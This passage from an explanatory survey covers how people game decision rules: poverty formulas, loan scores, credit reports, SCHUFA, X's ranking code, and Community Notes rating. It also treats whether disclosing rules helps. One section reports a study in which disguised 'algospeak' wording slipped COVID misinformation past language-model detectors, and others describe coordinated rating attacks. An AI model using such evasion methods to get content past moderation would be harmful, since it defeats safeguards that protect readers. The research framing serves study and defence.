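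Given the timing, the release of the formula is the most likely trigger, but not the only possible one. In the same years, residents were learning that they needed a low score and not just an interview, which gave politicians more reason to supply low scores. The government also told municipal officials in general about the formula, so there is no group of towns without it to compare against. In 2003 Colombia introduced a new questionnaire and kept the new formula secret, but the gaming continued. Camacho and Conover cite a later study that found individuals manipulating the second census.

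### Indonesia's secret formula

Indonesia has never released the formula it uses to help decide who receives benefits. Every three or four years, interviewers visit millions of households to ask about their homes and possessions, and officials explain at village meetings that the answers will help determine eligibility. Households can tell from the questions which possessions might count, but not how much each one matters.

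For *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (2020), Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues worked with the government to vary the 2015 questionnaire, which reached 25 million households. They randomly divided the country's 34 provinces so that interviewers asked about flat-screen televisions in some and the number of rooms in the others. A second random division determined whether interviewers asked about active SIM cards or modern toilets. The government used none of these answers in its formula, but households had no way of knowing that.

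About six months later, a separate national survey, unconnected to benefits, asked some 290,000 households about all four items. In the provinces with the television question, the share of households that reported owning a flat-screen television was 1.7 percentage points lower, or about 15%. A year later the difference had disappeared. The other three questions had no detectable effect at any point.

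Retail data covering 85% to 90% of sales show no fall in television purchases in those provinces. Purchases would have had to fall by 61% to explain the drop in reported ownership, so people kept buying televisions but some stopped reporting them. Televisions were a sensible thing to hide because few households had one and a family can put it under a cloth. Rooms are harder to hide because interviewers usually walk through them and can count them. Banerjee and colleagues calculated that if the formula had included televisions, denying ownership would have raised many households' chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items.

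The experiment is strong evidence that a complicated secret formula does not stop people from buying things they want. It is less informative about whether benefits went to the right people. Banerjee and colleagues measured answers in a later survey, not in the census that decided eligibility, and they did not check who received benefits. If some families hid a television from interviewers who had no say over their benefits, families may well have hidden more from interviewers who did.

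Secrecy is only one of several differences between the two countries. Municipal governments facing elections controlled the data in Colombia, while the national statistics agency collected it in Indonesia, where only a few people in Jakarta knew the formula. The number of features also matters. Indonesia's test used 34 housing characteristics and assets, so changing one rarely decides the outcome. When England and Scotland taxed houses by their windows in the 18th and 19th centuries, the rule was public and used a single feature, and owners boarded up their windows.

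### Loan officers and lenders

Banks have a problem like Colombia's when the employee who enters an applicant's data gains from an approval. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020) studies a bank that based its lending decisions on a score computed from recorded facts, to remove loan officers' personal judgment. But the bank rewarded its officers for loan volume, and they could enter an applicant's data more than once.

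When an application failed, loan officers often changed the data and tried again, especially when the score had just missed the cutoff. When the bank moved the cutoff, the repeated attempts shifted to scores that just missed the new one. Loans that took more attempts to approve were more likely to default, which suggests that many of the changes made applicants look safer than they were, though some may have corrected honest mistakes.

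On the toy scorecard for the car loan, lowering the recorded share of the credit limit in use from 31% to 29% adds 30 points, so an officer who rounds down one balance can turn a rejection into an approval without the applicant knowing. Hiding the formula from her doesn't prevent this, because the officer can learn how the score works by trying different numbers. He also spreads the effort of learning over hundreds of applications, unlike the subject in Hardt and colleagues' model. The bank could count attempts and treat a high number as a warning sign, but officers who found out would have a reason to work out the right numbers on paper first.

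A lender can also undermine a score without falsifying anything. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The Failure of Models that Predict Failure*, studied American subprime mortgages, which are home loans to riskier borrowers, from 1997 to 2006, when lenders sold a growing share of their loans to investors. A lender who keeps a loan cares about everything that affects repayment, including things that are hard to record, such as the borrower's job security. Investors see only a few reported figures, such as the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, so a lender who plans to sell the loan has little reason to look at anything else.

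In an invented example, 100 applicants have identical reported figures. Half have secure jobs and a 4% chance of default, and the other half have insecure jobs and a 20% chance. A lender that keeps its loans turns down the applicants with insecure jobs, so a model fitted to its records predicts a 4% default rate for anyone with these figures. A lender that plans to sell its loans approves all 100 applicants, and 12 default. The model predicts only 4 of those 12 defaults, even though every reported figure is accurate.

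Rajan and co-authors found this pattern in the data. As lenders sold more loans, they set interest rates increasingly on the reported figures alone, and those rates became worse predictors of default. A model fitted to the earlier period, when lenders sold fewer loans, predicted too few defaults later. Falling house prices could also make a model too optimistic, but its errors were concentrated among borrowers for whom unreported information matters most, which fits the change in lenders' behavior better. The Lucas critique applies here too, but the people whose behavior changed were the lenders choosing the borrowers, so a bank that tested its model only for false entries would have missed the problem.

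### What consumers can do to a credit score

Much of the "amounts owed" part of a FICO score depends on card utilization, the share of the credit limit in use. Card issuers usually report a balance once a month, often the one on the statement. Someone with a $5,000 limit who spends $2,000 a month and pays in full can therefore show up as using 40% of her limit. If she pays $1,500 just before the statement date, she shows up as using 10%.

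There are several ways to lower this figure, and they mean different things for a lender:

| What the borrower does | What changes besides the score |
|---|---|
| Spends less and keeps the balance low | She owes less, so she is probably a better risk |
| Pays off the card from savings | She saves interest but has less cash for emergencies |
| Pays a few days before the issuer reports | Almost nothing |
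| Gets a higher credit limit | She owes the same and can now borrow more |
| Moves the balance to a personal loan | She owes the same, perhaps at a lower interest rate |

Lenders cannot distinguish these cases using a single month's figure, but they can separate some of them using a longer record. FICO 10T, announced in 2020, takes into account how balances have changed over roughly the past two years. A borrower who clears her card once before applying for a mortgage should gain less under such a score than one who has kept her balance low throughout. Someone who pays early every month can still appear to use less credit than she does, but this takes some discipline and ready cash, so it may itself be a mild sign of a good borrower.

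Borrowers can also use someone else's credit record. A cardholder can add another person to an account as an authorized user, who may use the card but doesn't have to pay the bill. Many issuers report the account to the credit bureaus under both names, so a student whose mother adds her to a 20-year-old card may quickly gain a 20-year record of on-time payments. Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2013), in *Credit Where None Is Due?*, found that this can raise scores substantially, especially for people with short or thin credit histories.

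Companies began to sell the same advantage, paying cardholders with good records to add customers they had never met to their accounts. In 2007 FICO announced that its next score would ignore authorized-user accounts. That would have stopped the trade, but it would also have hurt people who really shared their finances, particularly married women whose main credit history was on a husband's card. American equal credit rules require lenders that consider credit history to include accounts that spouses share. In 2008 FICO changed course and said it would keep counting authorized users while limiting the benefit from rented accounts.

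The shared account corrects a gap in the credit record of a wife who has helped to pay the bill for years. A stranger who has paid a fee to share an account is gaming in Cofone and Strandburg's sense, because his own repayment hasn't changed. The mother's card is somewhere in between, since a lender can learn little from it about how the student handles debt, but it may indicate that somebody would help her if she fell behind.

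### A German score with published points

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, has gone much further than FICO in telling consumers how its score works. It holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population. According to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*, SCHUFA introduced its new score on March 17, 2026. The new score uses twelve criteria, down from about 100. SCHUFA publishes the points for each criterion, and the total runs from 100 to 999. Consumers and companies see the same score, and anyone can add up the points.

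SCHUFA's largest published scoring item depends directly on repayment. People with no record of a payment default get 264 points, more than a quarter of the maximum. Someone who has just settled a default gets 100 points, which rise to 135 after one year and 152 after two. SCHUFA calculates no score while a default is still open. Paying overdue bills is therefore the obvious way to improve one's position, and a lender should welcome it. A debtor may also be able to keep a bill off the record for a while by raising a weak objection, because companies can report an unpaid bill only if, among other conditions, the customer has not disputed it.

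Other criteria reward waiting. SCHUFA gives 24 points to people without a credit card, none to those who got their first card in the past six months, and up to 81 to those whose oldest card is at least 15 years old. A second criterion counts inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards over the past twelve months. SCHUFA awards 117 points for none, 82 for one, 44 for two and zero for three or more. Here is how the two criteria together treat someone who gets a first credit card and applies for nothing else:

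| Time since getting the card | Inquiry points | Card-age points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before applying | 117 | 24 | 141 |
| Under six months | 82 | 0 | 82 |
| Six months to a year | 82 | 14 | 96 |
| One year | 117 | 23 | 140 |
| Five years | 117 | 59 | 176 |
| Fifteen years | 117 | 81 | 198 |

A person who wants a loan next month would lose 59 points by getting a card now, and even after a year she would be no better off. Publishing these points gives her little opportunity for quick gaming, because she cannot make a new account older. The American trade in old accounts shows that scoring account age can fail if people can borrow somebody else's history. SCHUFA prevents one version of this, since current accounts that a person uses but does not hold do not affect the score.

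Inquiries are easier to influence. SCHUFA counts all account and card inquiries within 28 days as one, so a person who applies for three cards in the same month gets 82 points, while one who spreads the same three applications over half a year gets none. Comparison websites used to trigger a separate inquiry for every card, which penalized people for shopping around. The 28-day rule corrects that, but it also treats someone whom five banks have just turned down the same as a careful shopper. SCHUFA has also cut the weight of inquiries from 40% in its previous score for banks to about 20%, citing the growth of online shopping. Under Frankel and Kartik's model, any feature that people can easily manipulate should get a lower weight.

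The first evidence on how people have responded comes from complaints. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by Germany's federation of consumer organizations, analyzes cases that local advice centers recorded from March to May 2026. Some people felt they had to consider their score before changing providers or signing a contract. One, who regularly compared prices, complained of losing points for switching. If such people stay with an expensive bank or electricity supplier to protect their score, they lose money without becoming more likely to repay a loan.

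Many of the complaints suggest that publishing the points doesn't guarantee that people will understand their scores. Several people's ratings fell when the new score arrived, although their finances hadn't changed, and they couldn't find out why. A man with more than €300,000 in ready cash and no debts received a score of 695. Another could correct the recorded age of his address only by paying for an official certificate. These cases were especially striking, and vzbv warns that they don't show how common such problems are.

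In September 2026, the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* revealed that SCHUFA also uses models other than its published score, including a separate score for mortgages (Hesse, *Neuer Schufa-Score*, 2026). Companies can obtain additional credit data on request, according to *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026), though SCHUFA rejects the charge that it is less transparent than it claims. A lender that also consults an unpublished score has some protection against applicants who game the published one. But an applicant who has spent a year improving her published score may then find that the bank relied on something else. Since November 20, SCHUFA has also been legally required to disclose what affects its score most (Schaaf, *Schufa*, 2026).

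No published study appears to have measured whether the new score predicts defaults better or worse than the old one, or whether Germans have begun to game it. It is early for such a study, because the inquiry criterion covers the previous twelve months. Even someone who changed her habits on the first day will not have a full year of them on record until March 2027, and defaults take longer to appear. SCHUFA also replaced the formula when it published the points, so comparing default rates before and after would not separate the effect of the new formula from the effect of publishing it. The Kenyan phone experiment avoided this problem through random assignment, which a national credit bureau can hardly use once everyone can read the points.

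## Content moderation and ranking

People can work out part of a platform's rule even when the platform keeps it secret. Someone who posts a video can see within hours how many people watched it, change the wording and post again, and can compare results with thousands of others doing the same. By contrast, a borrower who stops applying for credit cards may wait a year before her SCHUFA score fully reflects it. The next section covers models of how people learn these rules.

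Posters also try to avoid features that moderation penalizes, such as banned words, while acquiring those that ranking rewards, such as a high predicted chance of replies.

### From a post to a decision

The simplest moderation rule is a list of banned terms. A more flexible method is a toxicity score, where a classifier rates how rude or hostile a comment seems and the platform picks a cutoff. Discourse, which makes forum software, offers a plugin that sends posts to Google's Perspective service and flags the most toxic for human moderators. Perspective has a live demo, so anyone can see how it scores a comment before posting it. The service will close on December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and forums that used it are turning to general-purpose language models.

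Ranking takes more steps. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced how X (formerly Twitter) chose posts for its main feed in code it released in 2025. The system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts and drops any that are more than 48 hours old or that the reader has already seen. A model then predicts the chance that this reader will like the post, reply to it, or engage in one of 13 other ways. The score is

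w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …,

where each p is a predicted chance and each w is the weight X gives to that kind of engagement. The code can then lower the score, for example by a quarter if the reader doesn't follow the author. Filters may also remove posts that X's language model, Grok, has labeled as spam or violent.

Here is how the sum works for one post, with invented chances and weights rounded from figures X published in the second half of 2026 (0.7 for a like, 5 for a reply and −50 for a click on "not interested"):

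| Version of the post | Like | Reply | "Not interested" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 5% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.035 |
| Adds a provocative question | 5% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.085 |
| Adds a question that also annoys people | 5% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.035 |

The question more than doubles the post's score unless it also drives readers away. The poster can learn from the published weights that replies are valuable, but not which words will raise the model's estimate of the chance of a reply.

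### Coded language

Some TikTok users write "le$bean" instead of "lesbian", or "yt" instead of "white", because they worry that the platform's software will hide or remove posts containing certain words (*Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, 2024). People call these disguised spellings algospeak. *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023) describes creators who use algospeak to try to avoid shadowbanning, in which a platform quietly shows someone's posts to fewer people. Creators who live off their videos lose income when their audience shrinks.

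Creators' beliefs about the rules may be wrong. A video can get few views because a filter hid it or because it bored people, and the creator can't tell which from the view count. If she respells a word and her next video does better by luck, she may credit the spelling, and others may copy her. Job applicants made a similar guess when they emphasized their analytical side for an AI assessor. Some users also respell words so that only certain people will understand them.

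Whether algospeak counts as gaming depends on the post. A woman who disguises the word "lesbian" in a video about her daily life is trying to prevent a mistake, which is closer to error correction than to gaming. Someone who disguises a video that encourages eating disorders is trying to evade a rule that correctly applies to it. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes how users invent new terms when old ones are banned, and also communicate through images and sounds that text filters don't check. These codes change fast, so lists of banned terms and sets of training examples soon go out of date.

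In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) measured how well disguising words works against language models. They wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19 and made 700 versions by disguising increasing shares of the words in seven ways. Seven models then judged whether each version contained misinformation. In a separate test, the models tried to recover the original words.

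The disguises that evaded detection best were also the hardest to understand. About three code words got half of the statements past GPT-4o-mini, but when the same model tried to recover the original from a version with a single unfamiliar code word, it succeeded only 40% of the time. It could usually read misspelled statements, but it also caught more than 80% of them even at the heaviest level of misspelling. Detection also fell with heavier disguise in nearly all the other combinations of model and method.

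People who share a community's slang would understand far more than a model reading one sentence on its own, so these figures probably understate how well code words work among insiders. But if nobody can decipher a sentence, letting it through is not much of a failure for a detector. Several of the models, including GPT-4o-mini, are well behind today's best, which may be better at reading such codes.

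### Seeking comments on Facebook

In January 2018 Facebook began to favor posts likely to start "meaningful social interactions". Comments and reshares counted most, according to *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024). The change also reduced the reach of Pages, the accounts that publishers, companies and politicians use.

A ranking rule that rewards comments can fill a feed with angrier posts even if nobody games it. People with extreme views comment more and tend to read more extreme articles, so the rule promotes those articles even if publishers don't change what they write. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) suggests that political posts stayed in feeds after Facebook's 2018 ranking change because they start arguments anyway. To detect gaming, researchers have to look at what publishers post, not just what users see.

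The same study also examined an earlier change, in June 2016, when Facebook started to favor posts from friends and family. Pages then posted more about politics than a statistical forecast had predicted, both in total and as a share of their output. That fits the idea that Pages turned to whatever still got attention, but 2016 was also an American election year, which could explain some of the increase.

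In January 2021, Facebook acted to reduce the visibility of news and political content in general, and *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) traces the decline that followed. A publisher that had spent three years learning to attract comments probably benefited little from that skill afterward.

Comments are only a rough proxy for what readers want. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports research showing that X's feed counts an angry reply as engagement and then shows the user more posts like the one that provoked it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* measured what readers want more directly, by asking them whether they wanted to see tweets like the ones in their feed. Posters can provoke a reply more easily than they can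 get a reader to answer yes to that question.

### X publishes its code

Twitter first published much of its ranking code in March 2023. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, pointed out that key parameters, the trained models and the data were missing. But an accompanying file listed weights that counted a reply as much as 27 likes, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with as much as 150. The code also multiplied the scores of authors who paid for a blue checkmark, by four for their followers and by two for everyone else, so anyone who read it could see that paying increased reach. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* named gaming as a potential risk of the release and noted that platforms change such weights often.

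Published code can also mislead the people who study it. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's 2025 code release replaced all 30 ranking weights with zeros. It also included code that X no longer ran, such as a rule that had helped paying authors reach people who didn't follow them. Paid status was still an input to the ranking model, but nobody outside X could tell whether it helped those authors.

In January 2026 X released a new version of its feed algorithm, which left most of the ranking to a large model instead of hand-built features. Musk promised an update every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers said little in the release would help them understand the feed. The next major release, on August 13, added the weights, the filters and a page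 where frequent posters can look up any labels on their account or posts, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, so they can check some of their suspicions about shadowbanning.

X's published code leaves out the instructions for the language model that looks for coordinated spam in replies. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* reports that a comment in the code gives the reason as reducing "gameability". But the code does show which kinds of accounts the spam check skips, which might be just as useful to a spammer.

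Advice on how to post appeared within days. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) covered the lessons for social media managers on August 17, and *X Opens Algorithm* (Houghton, 2026) did the same for musicians on August 28. These articles show demand for ways to use the code, but they don't show that people changed their posts or that any changes made the posts worse.

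In the December 2026 thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who reads every release, describes X's new labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. Under X's published description, a post with the reply label earns no points for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that the penalty was in force, because one switch is missing from the public code. The labels suggest that X considers such posts a problem, but people were trying to get replies this way long before August.

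No study appears to have compared gaming on X before and after any of these releases. One would be hard to do because X keeps changing the rule as well as publishing it. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) gives the reply weight as 13.5 in 2023 and 5.0 in the figures published in August 2026. Mick reports that the penalty for "not interested" grew from 43.2 points in August to 55.72 in December. If posters now fish for replies less often, the lower reward could be the reason, so the change would not by itself show how publication affected gaming. The lower reply weight fits Frankel and Kartik's model, though X may have had other reasons for it.

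### Manipulating Community Notes

Researchers can study gaming more closely in Community Notes, because X publishes both its algorithm and its data. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful (1, 0.5 or 0). The algorithm explains each rating as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ.

Here μ is how generous raters are overall, iᵤ is how generous this rater is, and iₙ is how helpful the note is. The last term is large when the rater's viewpoint, fᵤ, matches the note's, fₙ. X shows a note publicly only if iₙ is at least 0.40 and fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, among other conditions. If only one side likes a note, the algorithm attributes most of the praise to shared opinions, so the note needs support from people who usually disagree.

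It also needs enough of them. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that the algorithm in effect adds about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. If k real ratings average r after correction for the other terms, then

iₙ = r × k / (k + 8.97).

A note with an average of 0.6 therefore needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, and one with an average of 0.5 needs 36. This makes it harder for a few friends to push a note through, but it also makes it harder for honest writers to get notes published, just as a lender's higher cutoff makes it harder for honest applicants to get loans. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that met every other main requirement and found that a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. X publishes only about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post, when most of the post's eventual viewers have already seen it.

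Blocking a note may be easier than getting one published. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters, some of whom deliberately marked down notes they could see were helpful. The algorithm removes raters who often disagree with its final decisions, and this worked while bad raters were few. Once they made up about 12% of raters and consistently marked down helpful notes, they changed the final decisions, so the filter no longer identified them as bad raters. The algorithm then published no helpful notes.

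X has some 1.5 million raters, so 12% would be about 180,000 people, and a collapse of the whole system seems unlikely. A group that cares about only a few notes would need far fewer members. In the simulation, even when all raters were honest and rated a realistic number of notes, the algorithm left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished.

In September 2022 the platform began to score contributors on whether their ratings matched the final decision on each note, and newcomers needed a minimum score before they could write notes. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing the Auditors* that raters with minority viewpoints then moved toward the majority, which suggests that some were gaming the score. The share of raters with minority viewpoints fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and the average strength of their viewpoint, as the algorithm measures it, fell from 0.52 to 0.41.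 Among 1,202 people who rated both before and after the change, the correlation between shared viewpoint and a favorable rating dropped from 0.79 to 0.53.

Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as strategic conformity, in which people rate as they expect the majority to rate. But the link between viewpoint and rating would also weaken if people had become fairer. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022, weeks after the new scores arrived, could also have changed who took part and how they behaved. Two other findings support the strategic conformity interpretation. After the scoring change, controversial topics attracted relatively fewer notes, and the algorithm became worse at predicting ratings.

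One proposal is to give more influence to raters whose judgments are consistent after the algorithm accounts for their viewpoint, even if they often disagree with the majority. This predicted ratings better than X's method and removes the reward for conforming. However, an organized group could also be very consistent.

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) finds that ratings also jump immediately when a note becomes public, by 17% for notes that stayed up and 90% for notes that later disappeared. This pattern could come from opponents organizing to remove notes they dislike, or from many people seeing a weak note for the first time and independently rating it down.

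Laprevotte suggests publishing a note sooner if its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes X has already published. On past data, this rule would have published 35,945 additional notes, and the notes that both it and X selected would have appeared a median of 0.9 hours sooner. A note must also still qualify after one more rating that is as hostile as possible, which protects against a single angry rater but not a coordinated group.

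Meta keeps the algorithm for its version of Community Notes secret, but Laprevotte reports that the company still considers the system too slow and too easy to manipulate to extend its pilot to more countries. The system publishes only about 6% of proposed notes.

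## Does telling people the features make a rule easier to game?

Knowing a rule makes it easier to game. A borrower who knows that card balances count can pay hers down, while one who has to guess may spend money on changes that don't improve her score. Much of the evidence fits this. Companies cut back on Loughran and McDonald's negative words after 2011, and Colombian officials changed answers once they had the poverty formula. In the Kenyan phone experiment, disclosure raised the error of the standard rules by 23%, or by 9.3% if the decision-maker also switched to robust rules.

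But the argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that a secret rule stays secret, but people can learn about it from leaks and past decisions. The second is that the decision-maker would use the same rule either way, but a decision-maker who planned to disclose the rule could set a different cutoff or different weights. The third is that people's responses only do harm, but people can respond by improving, and some good applicants have to change their features to be accepted. When any of these assumptions fails, disclosure can make decisions more accurate.

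### The price of opacity

When a lender hides its rule, applicants still try to work it out. They ask friends who got loans and read advice online. While SCHUFA's formula was secret, a German project called OpenSCHUFA collected credit data from volunteers to reverse-engineer it. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, asked what happens when a lender uses a strategy-robust rule but keeps it secret. They defined the price of opacity as

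error when people respond to their guess at the rule − error when they respond to the rule itself.

If the price is positive, the lender would make fewer mistakes by disclosing.

The earlier lender has a cutoff of 650, and its applicants will buy up to 50 points. If it discloses the cutoff, all the good risks (true scores of 600 or more) get loans and no bad risks do. If it keeps the cutoff secret and everyone guesses 640, good risks from 600 to 639 buy only enough points to reach 640, and those from 640 to 649 buy none because they think they already qualify. Both groups are rejected, which is a quarter of all good risks if their scores are spread evenly from 600 to 800. If everyone guesses 660 instead, only 5% of good risks miss out. These are the applicants from 600 to 609, who give up because they think they need more than 50 points.

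People who game a rule aim for the lowest score they think will pass, so they bunch at the cutoff they have guessed. A small misunderstanding that puts them off by a few points can then change the outcome for all of them.

Ghalme and colleagues proved that everyone whose decision changes because of secrecy goes from approval to rejection. Some of these people are unqualified, and the lender is glad to lose them. The others are qualified. The price of opacity is the share of qualified people in this group minus the share of unqualified ones, both measured against the whole population. It must be positive if

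share of people whose decision changes > 2 × error of the disclosed rule.

Some people would be approved if the rule were disclosed but are rejected when it is secret. The unqualified people in this group would have been wrongly approved under disclosure, so they can't outnumber the disclosed rule's mistakes. If the group is more than twice as large as the number of mistakes, most of the people in it must be qualified. In the example, the disclosed rule makes no mistakes, so everyone rejected because of secrecy is qualified, and the lender loses by rejecting them.

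Secrecy has the opposite effect when the cutoff hasn't been raised to account for gaming. If the lender announces a cutoff of 600, bad risks from 550 to 599 all get in. If it keeps the cutoff secret and everyone guesses 590, none of those bad risks reach 600, and good risks pass without changing anything. The usual case for secrecy is therefore sound for a lender that has not raised its cutoff, but a lender that has raised it needs good applicants to know what score they must reach.

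### Simulated applicants in the dark

Ghalme and colleagues first tested a rule with a single feature. Each simulated applicant saw some past cases with the lender's decisions and used them to guess the rule. With about 30 cases, the guesses were almost right. But even with 100 cases, keeping the rule secret raised the lender's error by about 30 percentage points, and more cases hardly reduced the increase.

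Their second test used 20,222 loan records from Prosper, an American platform where people lend to each other, and six features that borrowers can change, such as card utilization and the number of credit inquiries. When simulated applicants knew the rule, the robust rule was about as accurate as an ordinary one on data that nobody had gamed. When they had to guess it from a few cases, its error was about 9 points higher, and even with 4,096 cases each it was about 4 points higher. With few cases, roughly half of the qualified applicants were rejected under secrecy but would have been approved under disclosure.

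Prosper also had a social network, so the researchers could give each applicant the cases of her friends and her friends' friends. One woman would have been approved on her true features, but lenders had turned down all but one of her contacts. She misjudged the rule, changed her features and was rejected. Another applicant needed only a small change to be approved, but had too few contacts to learn this, so didn't try. Secrecy therefore favors people who know many other borrowers.

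Applicants can protect themselves by aiming past their guess. In a further simulation, this closed the gap only when they had about 1,000 cases each and used up to a tenth of their budget on the safety margin.

These were simulated responses, and the "qualified" applicants were those to whom Prosper had given a good risk grade, not those who repaid. The harm from secrecy also depends on how the population is distributed, and in one of the simulations secrecy was better however many cases applicants saw. Most importantly, the lender in the model assumes that everyone knows its secret rule. Ghalme and colleagues showed that a lender could fit its rule to applicants' guesses if it knew how they would guess, so the harm comes from hiding a rule without knowing what people believe about it.

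In the Kenyan experiment, which observed real responses, the robust rules were instead more accurate when hidden. One likely reason is that they had no cutoff, so a wrong guess could not turn a full payment into nothing, and people did not have to game the rules to receive roughly the right amount. The loss of accuracy from hiding a rule is therefore mainly a concern for pass-or-fail decisions with a raised standard.

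### Disclosure that makes people take a course

Ghalme and colleagues treat all responses as gaming, but *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) allows some of them to be improvements. In its model, an employer uses two features. Education is causal because it makes anyone more productive, and everybody knows it counts. The other feature, like wearing glasses, is only correlated with talent and is very easy to fake. Applicants don't know which feature that is unless the employer tells them.

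This example uses invented numbers that satisfy the model's conditions. An employer offers short contracts that pay $10,000. Half of its 100 applicants are able and produce work worth $16,000, while the others produce work worth nothing. A course adds $4,000 to the value of anyone's work. Of the able applicants, 80% wear glasses, compared with 20% of the others. The amounts below are in thousands of dollars, and applicants' gains are their pay minus what they spend on the course.

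| Cost of the course (able / less able) | Employer's profit, secret | Employer's profit, disclosed | Applicants' gains, secret | Applicants' gains, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 12 | 140 | 500 | 500 | 250 |
| 11 / 12 | 140 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| 1 / 1.5 | 340 | 200 | 375 | 875 |
| 1 / 12 | 500 | 500 | 450 | 450 |

In the first row, nobody takes the course while the rule is secret. Glasses already give an able applicant an 80% chance of a contract. The course would raise that to 100%, but the increase is worth only $2,000 to her and the course costs $5,000. The employer hires everyone with glasses, 40 able people and 10 others. Once it discloses the rule, everyone wears glasses, so they no longer help it pick out able applicants. Able applicants now have to take the course to stand out, and the others can't afford to copy them. The employer hires 50 able and better trained people, so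 its profit more than triples, while the applicants' gains fall by half.

If the course is too expensive even for able applicants, disclosure destroys the only useful feature. The employer can't tell people apart and hires nobody, because hiring at random would lose money. If the course is cheap for everyone, they all take it under either policy. Disclosure then gets everyone hired, which is good for applicants and bad for the employer. If the course is cheap for the able and too expensive for the rest, it separates them perfectly, so the glasses don't matter.

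The employer and the applicants usually want opposite policies. Wang and colleagues also report that both can gain over a range of moderate costs, if education adds enough to productivity.

Surprisingly, they find that an employer can have more reason to disclose a correlated feature when it predicts well, because keeping such a feature secret gives able applicants less reason to take the course. If the course costs them $2,500, they take it when 70% of them wear glasses, because the remaining 30% chance is worth $3,000. When 80% wear glasses, the remaining 20% chance is worth only $2,000, so they don't take it.

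The employer could get the same benefit by ignoring glasses, but only if applicants believed it would. While the feature is secret and predicts well, the employer is tempted to use it. Publishing it removes that temptation because the feature stops being a useful predictor. In Frankel and Kartik's model, a lower weight helps by discouraging gaming. Here everyone games the published feature, and the employer benefits from what applicants do about the other one.

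The model gives employers a reason not to judge disclosure only by how much predictive power a feature would lose. It has not been tested on real applicants, though, and the employer in the model gains from disclosure only if a causal feature exists, applicants have the means to improve it, and the employer can check that they really did.

### Telling people part of the rule

A decision-maker can also say something true but incomplete. An employer might name the topics of an interview, and a university might say it does not consider race. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, model such statements as eliminating some of the rules that people thought possible. Each person then chooses her features by weighing what she believes is her chance of acceptance against the effort or expense of changing them.

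In the paper's example, under full disclosure, the best cutoff gives the right decision for 55% of people. Partial disclosure, which leaves people unsure between that cutoff and a lower one, gives the right decision for everyone. But people had considered only those two cutoffs to begin with, so disclosing nothing would have worked equally well.

Comparing full, partial and no disclosure requires at least three possible cutoffs. Suppose there is one applicant at each score from 550 to 699, so there are 50 bad risks and 100 good ones. Approval is worth 5 and each extra point costs 0.1, as before. The lender's cutoff is 620, but applicants think there is a 30% chance that it is 590, a 20% chance that it is 620 and a 50% chance that it is 660. The lender can announce the cutoff, say nothing, or say only that it isn't 660. The last row shows what happens if the lender instead raises the cutoff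 to 650 and announces it.

| Cutoff | What the lender says | Bad risks approved | Good risks rejected | Total spent by good risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 620 | "The cutoff is 620" | 30 | 0 | 21 |
| 620 | Nothing | 0 | 10 | 38 |
| 620 | "The cutoff is not 660" | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| 650 | "The cutoff is 650" | 0 | 0 | 127.5 |

When the lender announces the cutoff of 620, bad risks with scores from 570 to 599 buy enough points to qualify. When it doesn't announce the cutoff, reaching 620 adds only 20% to an applicant's perceived chances, which is worth 1, so she will pay for at most 10 points. Good risks with scores from 600 to 609 would need more than that, so they don't buy any. Some applicants who would have passed anyway also spend money to reach 660.

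Once the lender rules out 660, the probabilities become 60% for 590 and 40% for 620. Going from 590 to 620 is now worth 2, or 20 points. Every good risk is within 20 points of 620, so they all go to 620. A bad risk either already has 590 or can reach it at a lower cost, and going on to 620 would cost her more than it's worth. The lender makes no mistakes, and good risks spend a sixth of what they would with an announced cutoff of 650.

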